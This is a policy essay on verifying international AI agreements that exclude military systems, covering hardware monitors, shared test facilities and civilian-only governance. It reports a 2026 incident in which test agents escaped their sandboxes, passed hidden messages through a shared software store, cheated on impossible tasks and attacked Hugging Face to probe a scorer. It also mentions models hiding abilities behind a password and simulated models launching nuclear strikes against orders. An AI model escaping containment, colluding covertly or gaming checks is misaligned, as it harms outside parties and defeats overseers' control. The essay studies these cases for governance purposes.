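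The experiment was also small, using one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as a trillion-parameter model. The operator used standard disguises and didn't adapt them to the detector. At a military site, a record of electric current would also show when the machines are busy, so a rival could notice a surge in the week before an attack. The host could ask for a delay before the inspectors received the record, but that would also delay the discovery of any cheating.

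A third type of device sits on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that computes a commitment for everything that enters or leaves and passes only the commitments to the inspectors. The operator keeps the original data. If the inspectors later challenge a record, the operator sends the original to a closed facility, which checks that it matches the commitment and that the declared computation produces that output.

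The design's glass splitters send each side an identical copy of the light in the cable, so the host can read exactly what the inspectors receive and neither side has to trust a processor that the other made. This matters because a malicious change deep inside a chip can be almost impossible to find. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, but they expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

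Inspectors would not need to challenge every record. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of hitting at least one false record. This method suits rules about bulk activity, such as training, which leaves a great many records, but not rules about rare acts. If only one record in a million breaks the rule, perhaps because someone asked the model to choose a target, the same 3,200 challenges would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it.

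AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat the same work, which makes it harder to check a computation by replaying it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that a cheat could blame a mismatch on this noise or hide messages in it. Software that gives identical results every time would remove the excuse, and according to the paper, DeepSeek has described such software for its V4 model.

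For the excluded systems, the more serious problem is that the device monitors only what passes through the cables. Cankaya and colleagues designed it for companies whose customers are elsewhere, which gain little from a secret computation if its results can't get out. Intelligence analysts may work in the same building as the machines, so they could use results that never leave it. The design also relies on someone guarding the building against hidden connections, and it leaves undeclared data centres to other methods.

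Devices inside or attached to the chip could in principle check much more, including which data went into a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a processor that would monitor the AI chip and wipe its own secrets if anyone broke in, but concludes that the processor still needs research and development. States would also have to trust a part they could not fully examine. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so they favour simpler devices outside the chip.

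### Testing a secret model in a shared data centre

None of these devices would show whether a classified model can, for example, break into a power company's network. Somebody has to test the model to find that out. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard together, preferably in a third country. A test there would go roughly like this.

1. The defence ministry gives the other side a commitment to the model's weights, taken while the model is in use.
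2. It sends the encrypted weights to the shared data centre, where the machines confirm that they match the commitment.
3. The other side sends its test. The ministry first inspects the code for anything that could smuggle out secrets.
4. The machines run the test, and both sides receive only the agreed result, such as "below the limit".
5. The machines delete the model and the test, and both sides verify the deletion.

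The report suggests that when a rule is too vague or a result too ambiguous for a machine to judge, human assessors could examine the model and send out a single yes or no. Because they would learn military secrets, they might have to accept a ban on certain jobs for some years. In an extreme case they might have to live in isolation for years, which the report describes as usually unworkable.

A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but twenty are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, so a rival that could keep asking might work out a great deal about the model. The two sides would need to agree in advance on the number and subject of the questions. The ministry will also want to read the tests before they run, while the other side will want to keep them secret so that the ministry can't train its model to pass. The report suggests making the equipment public and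 hiding the test questions, with further checks on the hidden parts, which would reduce the conflict but not end it.

Both sides would also have to trust the machines. Some leading chips already offer *confidential computing*, which keeps data inaccessible even to the computer's owner. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state, which is the kind of attacker they would face here. If the protection failed, the rival could obtain the weights of a classified model, a far greater loss than anything an inspector might see at a base. Each side could keep the right to wipe the machines at any moment, which would help if soldiers tried to seize them but not if the weights had already been copied elsewhere.

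Inspectors would also need to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. The commitment partly solves this, because changing even one weight changes the string. A device at the military site could compute the string for whatever model is loaded there, and the inspectors could compare it with the string for the model they tested. But a ministry that wanted to cheat would use machines without such a device, so the check is only as reliable as the chip count. Inspectors would have to repeat the check whenever the ministry changed the model, which could be every month for an army that wants each new release quickly.

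The string also can't show whether a developer has trained its model to hide an ability until someone types a password. The shared data centre would correctly certify that such a model is the one in use, but its results would still be wrong about what the model can do.

For some excluded systems, the same idea could be used with much less effort. In the invented case of one company and four models, the ministry could disclose the string for its classified copy. If it matched the string for the trusted-customer version, evaluators could test that version instead, and the ministry would reveal only which product it uses. Evaluators would learn much less from a mismatch, because the string changes completely whether the ministry has altered one weight or trained a new model from scratch.

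### Letting the host run the tests

A state that rejects all of this could still test its own classified models by an agreed method and report whether they passed. Harack and colleagues call such arrangements *indirect verification*. In civil aviation, shipping and finance, an international body often checks whether a country has adopted and enforces the common rules, and leaves the detailed inspections to the country's own regulator. In another version, states send experts to review one another's oversight systems.

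A host that uses its own testers reveals almost nothing, so a defence ministry would probably accept this test sooner than any other. But the testers work for the state under suspicion, which could give them the wrong model, train the model to pass or lie about the result. A foreign evaluator would therefore mainly learn that the state has a testing procedure.

The host could make lying riskier by committing to the model, the questions and the answers on the day of the test. Years later, when the model was obsolete, a neutral body could open a random selection of these commitments and repeat the tests. Harack and colleagues discuss such delays, which could start long and shorten as the parties gained confidence. Delayed checks would be useful against a government that expects to be in the treaty for decades, but they would do little to reassure a rival that fears an attack within months.

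### Satellites, spies and insiders

Every proposal so far depends on finding the sites and machines that a state leaves out of its declarations, and other states would have to do much of that searching on their own. Satellite images can show a large data centre's construction, cooling equipment and power lines, from which analysts can roughly estimate how many chips it holds, but the images can't show what the chips are computing. There may also be no large building to photograph if developers can spread training over many small sites, as Harack et al. and Scher and Thiergart expect.

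Intelligence agencies sometimes learn much more. Harack and colleagues warn against relying on this, since a source can be lost when the target improves its security. A government may also be unable to use what it knows. If it accuses a rival of running an undeclared site, it may have to choose between showing its evidence, which could expose the source, and asking others to believe it without evidence.

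The two studies disagree about how much insiders can help with verification. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective and can verify a wide range of claims. Harack and colleagues imagine a programme in which people who know about the work regularly travel to a neutral place where they can safely report violations. They conclude that it could help in open fields such as academic research but not with armed forces or secret government projects. The state could keep the forbidden work away from anyone in the programme, choose loyal people, or threaten their families. For the excluded systems, Harack and colleagues' view is more convincing, since an army picks its people for discretion and can punish them for talking. Defectors do sometimes expose secret programmes, but a treaty can't rely on that happening.

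Weak methods can be strong in combination. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of defeating one method and a 5 per cent chance of defeating another, so the chance of defeating both is 1 per cent if the two are independent. Independence is hard to achieve here, because a current probe, a cable device and a shared data centre all fail if the forbidden work happens on an undeclared chip.

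### How other proposals treat military sites

None of the main technical proposals relies on leaving military sites out. Harack and colleagues propose methods meant for the most secret users. They also consider a temporary compromise in which a state could exempt a limited number of sites or computations at first, but would gradually lose these exemptions. Other states could still estimate roughly how much of its compute was military from the number of exemptions it used.

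Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will be closely involved in the largest AI projects and that any cheat will be a state with ample resources, which leaves hardly any separate civilian sector to inspect. A 2025 study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues defines the AI work to be verified by its scale, as work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It describes six layers of verification. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate monitoring devices and three on people, so that a failure in one need not ruin the others. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, went further in November 2025 and drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and verify how their owners used them. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building an AI far more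 capable than humans, and a secret military project that built one would defeat it just as a commercial project would.

These authors can include military sites on paper because they are asking what would be technically sufficient. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a later survey of chip-based methods, says that a verifier must cover all compute above the chosen threshold. It explicitly leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which a negotiator would face from the start.

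### Weapons, and how a military model will behave

The proposals work least well for AI inside weapons, which move around, operate out of contact and can be captured. Harack and colleagues consider four things a state might try to prove about such a weapon.

A state could show that a weapon's AI has no access to certain functions, such as firing. But an inspector who studied the wiring closely enough to confirm this would also learn how to defeat the weapon, and a computer elsewhere could still send the order to fire. The state could instead show that the weapon has too little computing power to act on its own, but this raises much the same worry about revealing the design.

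A third possibility is to prove that the weapon runs a model that has passed a test. But the army could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. Special hardware might lock an approved model into the weapon, but it doesn't exist yet and would also block ordinary updates. Finally, the weapon could keep sealed records of what it did, for a neutral body to examine after the war. This technology is the least speculative of the four, although a weapon on a long mission might not be able to store everything. States might accept such records to discourage unlawful use, but the records would be examined too late to stop any that occurred.

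Even with full access to a military model, inspectors might be unable to predict what it would do in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, state that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Their position paper reports no experiments of its own, but draws on studies in which researchers put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In one, all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. In another, some of the twelve models launched nuclear strikes against orders. Developers have long since replaced those models, and a simulated country is a poor substitute for a real command system. The broader point still holds, because a model can behave well in tests and differently in use. Help Net Security compares this to malicious software that appears harmless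 until it leaves the laboratory.

Fujimoto and Benz propose research on a system that would monitor compute for military AI alone, the opposite of a civilian-only agreement. They hope it would avoid burdening commercial developers. They also suspect that more compute increases danger more predictably in military AI than in AI generally, but they have not yet tested this. Like a civilian-only agreement, the system would depend on separating military from civilian AI, and a state could evade it by training a military model in a commercial data centre.

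## What could a civilian-only agreement still achieve?

Nobody has yet built most of the devices and shared buildings needed to check a secret model. For the next few years, governments may therefore have to choose between an agreement that covers only civilian AI and no agreement. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) made a detailed case for starting with civilian AI. Trager and Harack later worked on the Oxford study of verification, which considered military systems, so they seem to have meant civilian AI as a starting point, not a permanent limit.

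### The 2023 proposal

Trager and colleagues count all AI as civilian except what a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. This definition depends on who builds the AI, so it would exclude none of the models in the invented case of one company and four models. Elsewhere in the same report, they base the distinction on how the AI is used, which would exclude two of the four. The choice between these definitions matters more now than it did in 2023, because it determines whether a civilian agreement would cover most of the advanced AI that governments are known to use.

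Trager and colleagues put civilian AI first partly because they expected the serious risks to appear there first, since private firms led the field. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. The researchers also thought civilian rules were feasible because governments were already discussing them at home, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. Regulators could also test monitoring methods on companies before anyone asked armed forces to accept them.

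A proposed International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Each country's own regulator would license large training runs, the firms running them and the bigger data centres. The organization would check that the country's rules met a common standard and that the regulator enforced them. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls below international standards.

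This design keeps company secrets in their home country, but it would give foreign evaluators no access to leading American or Chinese models. The organisation would inspect firms directly only where a state agreed, and Trager and colleagues expected this mainly from countries that lacked the means to inspect firms themselves. The American and Chinese governments would each have to trust what the other country's regulator reported about that country's models. A model access arrangement would go further, but it could use the same trade penalties.

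### The Hugging Face attack

Companies still build the leading models, and the best-documented serious accident so far happened at one of those companies. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, running them on isolated virtual computers with fewer safeguards than its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models reached the internet and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of the damage.

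The test ran many agents, copies of a model that each work through a task alone. They were supposed to be unable to communicate, but some found a way to leave messages in a software store they all used. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

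Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had already worked out the answers by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents found their answers, so the attack did not raise their scores.

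The case is some evidence that serious risks would appear in civilian laboratories first, but it is weaker than it looks, because an intelligence agency whose AI agents escaped would probably not publish a report about it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. There is no obvious reason why a military laboratory running similar models would do better.

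The attack also affects how negotiators should define civilian AI. Evaluators with access only to the models on sale would have missed the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never meant to release it. An agreement that exempted research models, as the Council of Europe's convention largely does, would also have excluded it.

Even invited investigators found the access barely sufficient. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and the company provided more data after they pointed out gaps in what they had seen. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. METR now wants investigators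 of such incidents to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A rival government's evaluators would probably get much less access than that.

### Are civilian rules really easier to agree?

Since 2023, the rules with some means of enforcement, such as the EU's AI Act, have covered civilian AI and left military AI out, as Trager and colleagues would have predicted. But Trager and colleagues also presumed that the leading AI states would soon have regulators with licensing or similar powers, and the United States has no such regulator.

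Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* notes that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing body, which they call CAISSI (apparently CAISI under a new name), has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models last year, compared with one from British developers. China's government has far more power over its companies, but it divides AI safety work among several agencies and has no specialised central institute for it. The US currently has no licensing system for the proposed organisation to certify.

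Military AI has not always been the harder subject to agree on. In November 2026 Trump and Xi reportedly agreed that humans should take part in military decisions, while the plans for commercial models covered only incident warnings and an exchange of testing practices. Promises about military AI are easy to make when nobody has to verify them. Trager and colleagues were probably right that companies will face rules backed by inspections before militaries do, but they were too optimistic about how soon.

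Civilian inspections also seem unlikely to lead to military ones. The voluntary American nuclear inspections never covered working weapons sites, and American and Soviet inspectors gained access to each other's missile bases only through separate treaties. Civilian inspections may train good inspectors without making military leaders more willing to admit them.

Civilian rules can still affect military AI indirectly. Trager and colleagues expected this because armed forces rely on civilian technology, and that reliance has grown as defence ministries have adopted commercial models. If a regulator made a company train its base model not to break out of test environments, a classified copy would start with the same training. The ministry could undo that training but would have little reason to, since it wouldn't want agents that attack the wrong target. It would have more reason to remove a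 refusal to discuss targeting, and the classified network might not have the filters that run outside the model.

### The objection from AI Now

Critics can also point to the shared base model to argue against treating commercial AI as safe. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that commercial models themselves carry much of the military risk. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, and Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal.

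Khlaaf and colleagues think governments have worried too much about models that might help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and too little about what armed forces already use AI for, such as surveillance and finding targets. Developers train commercial models on large amounts of personal information, which can also help an army identify and follow people. They argue that no known method reliably keeps a trained model from exposing that information. A company that sells such a model may therefore be spreading a military capability without intending to.

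They cite Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three Israeli systems used in Gaza that relied on personal data and, they say, contributed to a heavy civilian death toll. They acknowledge that these were not general-purpose models of the kind companies sell. They also describe proposals to use commercial models in targeting, but give no case of someone extracting a target list from one. Their evidence that personal data matters in targeting is good, but their evidence that commercial language models have already become a source of targets is much weaker.

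Khlaaf and colleagues also criticised a 2023 US executive order that required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Almost no model had passed that threshold, so the order exempted the models that armed forces were using. That part of the criticism is now dated, since Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about five times that many operations. The underlying problem remains because a small model that picks out vehicles in drone footage may never come near any such threshold.

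They suggest that governments may need to separate military models from commercial ones altogether. Nobody can trace all the data and human labour that went into a commercial model, so an enemy could have planted a hidden weakness in it. They concede that a purely military model would still make mistakes and could still leak what it learned.

Following this advice to separate military from commercial models might improve military security, but it would make a civilian-only agreement less useful to a rival. While armed forces use commercial base models, evaluators of those models can learn something about military AI, especially if they test for surveillance and targeting as well as knowledge of weapons. If governments built separate military models instead, commercial tests would reveal almost nothing about them.

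### Leaving out the most dangerous uses

Others object that a civilian-only agreement leaves out the AI most likely to cause a catastrophe. Trager and colleagues largely agree. They write that militaries control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, and that competition between armed forces can be much more severe than competition between firms. Their example is the first nuclear test, which went ahead although scientists on the project believed there was a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. They add that states behind in a race may have the strongest incentive to cut corners. They wanted work on military AI to proceed in parallel, but put civilian AI first because they thought work on it could move faster.

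The objection is strongest for AI that controls weapons and weaker for abilities such as hacking, which companies now develop themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found and used previously unknown flaws in another company's software, an ability any military cyber unit would want. An evaluator with good access to OpenAI's models could have measured that ability, but could not have learned whether a government had connected a similar model to a list of a rival's power stations. A civilian-only agreement can therefore cover many dangerous abilities, but not what armed forces do with them.

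The exclusion also has a legal defence. Recital 24 of the EU's AI Act describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Trager, Kreps and Harack make a similar but less specific case in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, where they say they expect military and intelligence systems to require a different regulatory approach.

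This is a sensible argument for separate rules, because knowing how to test a chatbot doesn't qualify a regulator to judge whether an air strike was proportionate. But it leaves open who should check the military systems, since the laws of war give no rival the right to test a targeting model before an army uses it.

### Five things states might want

The exclusion does very different amounts of damage depending on what the agreement is for.

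| Aim | Does the exclusion defeat it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of accidents | Partly | Companies can report their own accidents, but a military failure is the one a rival could most easily mistake for an attack. |
| Shared testing methods | No | Governments can explain how they test without showing a model, though some methods will stay secret. |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals and terrorists | Mostly not | These groups are far more likely to get a commercial model than one on a classified network. |
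| Capping the most powerful training runs | Yes, unless inspectors also count military chips | A state could exceed the cap at an excluded site. |
| Reassurance about a rival's military strength | Yes | Commercial tests can show some of what a rival has, but not what it lacks. |

The channel that the United States and China plan to use to warn each other of AI incidents may not exclude military AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement as referring to "SI incidents" and the Chinese statement as referring to "AI incidents", and neither quoted sentence limits the channel to civilian systems. In November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development. Bessent said that it should let either side warn the other promptly, according to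 the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

A government can't warn promptly about an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its agents until 20 July. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realise what it meant.

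If the victim had been a Chinese cloud company, the Chinese government could have watched an attack from American machines for more than a week before anyone in Washington could explain it. A useful channel would therefore let the victim's government ask whether the attackers were the other country's agents, and would set a deadline for the answer. The United States would first have to require its companies to help answer.

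None of this requires access to a model, so the exclusion does limited harm. The exclusion would matter if the agents belonged to a military cyber unit, because the government could refuse to answer and the refusal might look like an admission. A duty to report that depended on the damage, regardless of who owned the agents, would avoid some of this trouble. The two governments could also study how such a crisis might develop, which wouldn't require access to any system. Kitsch Liao told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war are still lacking.

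**Shared testing methods.** Exchanging methods requires even less access. Trager and colleagues think some standards can be written without much knowledge of the newest models, such as tests for bias or for whether a model gives instructions for terrorism. Other standards are more sensitive. To set a sensible limit on computing, for example, a government has to know how much the latest algorithms can achieve with a given amount, and it may not want to tell a rival. It could recommend a limit without explaining why, much as states give the IAEA intelligence without revealing their sources, but other governments would find the recommendation less convincing.

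A defence ministry could privately run the shared tests on its own classified models. A rival would get no proof that it had done so, but the tests might still prevent an accident. The main danger of sharing tests is that a good test of hacking ability also helps a developer train a model that is better at hacking, so the two sides would probably keep their best cyber tests to themselves.

Access to civilian models helps most with keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals and terrorists. Two rival countries could agree, for instance, that no company will publish the weights of a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Evaluators from both countries would test each model a company plans to release, with its safeguards off. The agreement would be useful even if both armies kept more capable models, as long as those models stayed secret.

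Trager and colleagues note that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council also share an interest in preventing smaller actors from threatening them, for example with openly available models. They compare this to the nuclear powers' shared interest in stopping other states from getting the bomb.

The exclusion leaves some gaps. Someone could steal a government version with few safeguards, or a state could give one to an armed group it supports. Open release is a bigger problem, because nobody can recall a model's weights after a company has published them. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to become about as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. An agreement would have to persuade companies, especially China's open-model developers, to hold back some of their best products, which would be difficult even if no army used AI.

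A civilian-only agreement could still cap the most powerful training runs. Trager and colleagues suggested, for example, requiring licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The first threshold is now low, at about one-twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4, but the two work well together because a company that wanted to train a leading model in a reasonable time would need a data centre large enough to require a licence. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 per cent of top speed would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ operations and almost eight years to reach 10²⁶.

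A military data centre would need no licence, so a government could use it to exceed any cap on training runs. For now, a limit on companies might still cover nearly all of the largest runs, since there is no public evidence of a state training a frontier model for itself. But the limit would also give governments a reason to start training their own. Trager and colleagues proposed a register of who owns AI chips, partly because it could help later efforts to regulate military AI. If the register included military chips from the beginning, other states could at least see whether an army had enough to exceed the cap. The agreement would no longer be purely civilian, although inspectors would learn only how many chips the army had.

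The proposal by Trager and colleagues would be a poor way to reassure a country about a rival's military strength, and they did not offer it for that purpose. If American evaluators found that a Chinese commercial model could do what OpenAI's agents did in July, they would reasonably conclude that the Chinese armed forces could have the same ability. If they did not find this ability, they would still not know what those forces had added to the model or whether they used a different one.

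Access could therefore add to a government's fears. In an agreement about military strength, a dangerous result might only persuade one side to build more. The same result could be welcome in an agreement about criminals, because it would give both sides a reason to delay the model's release.
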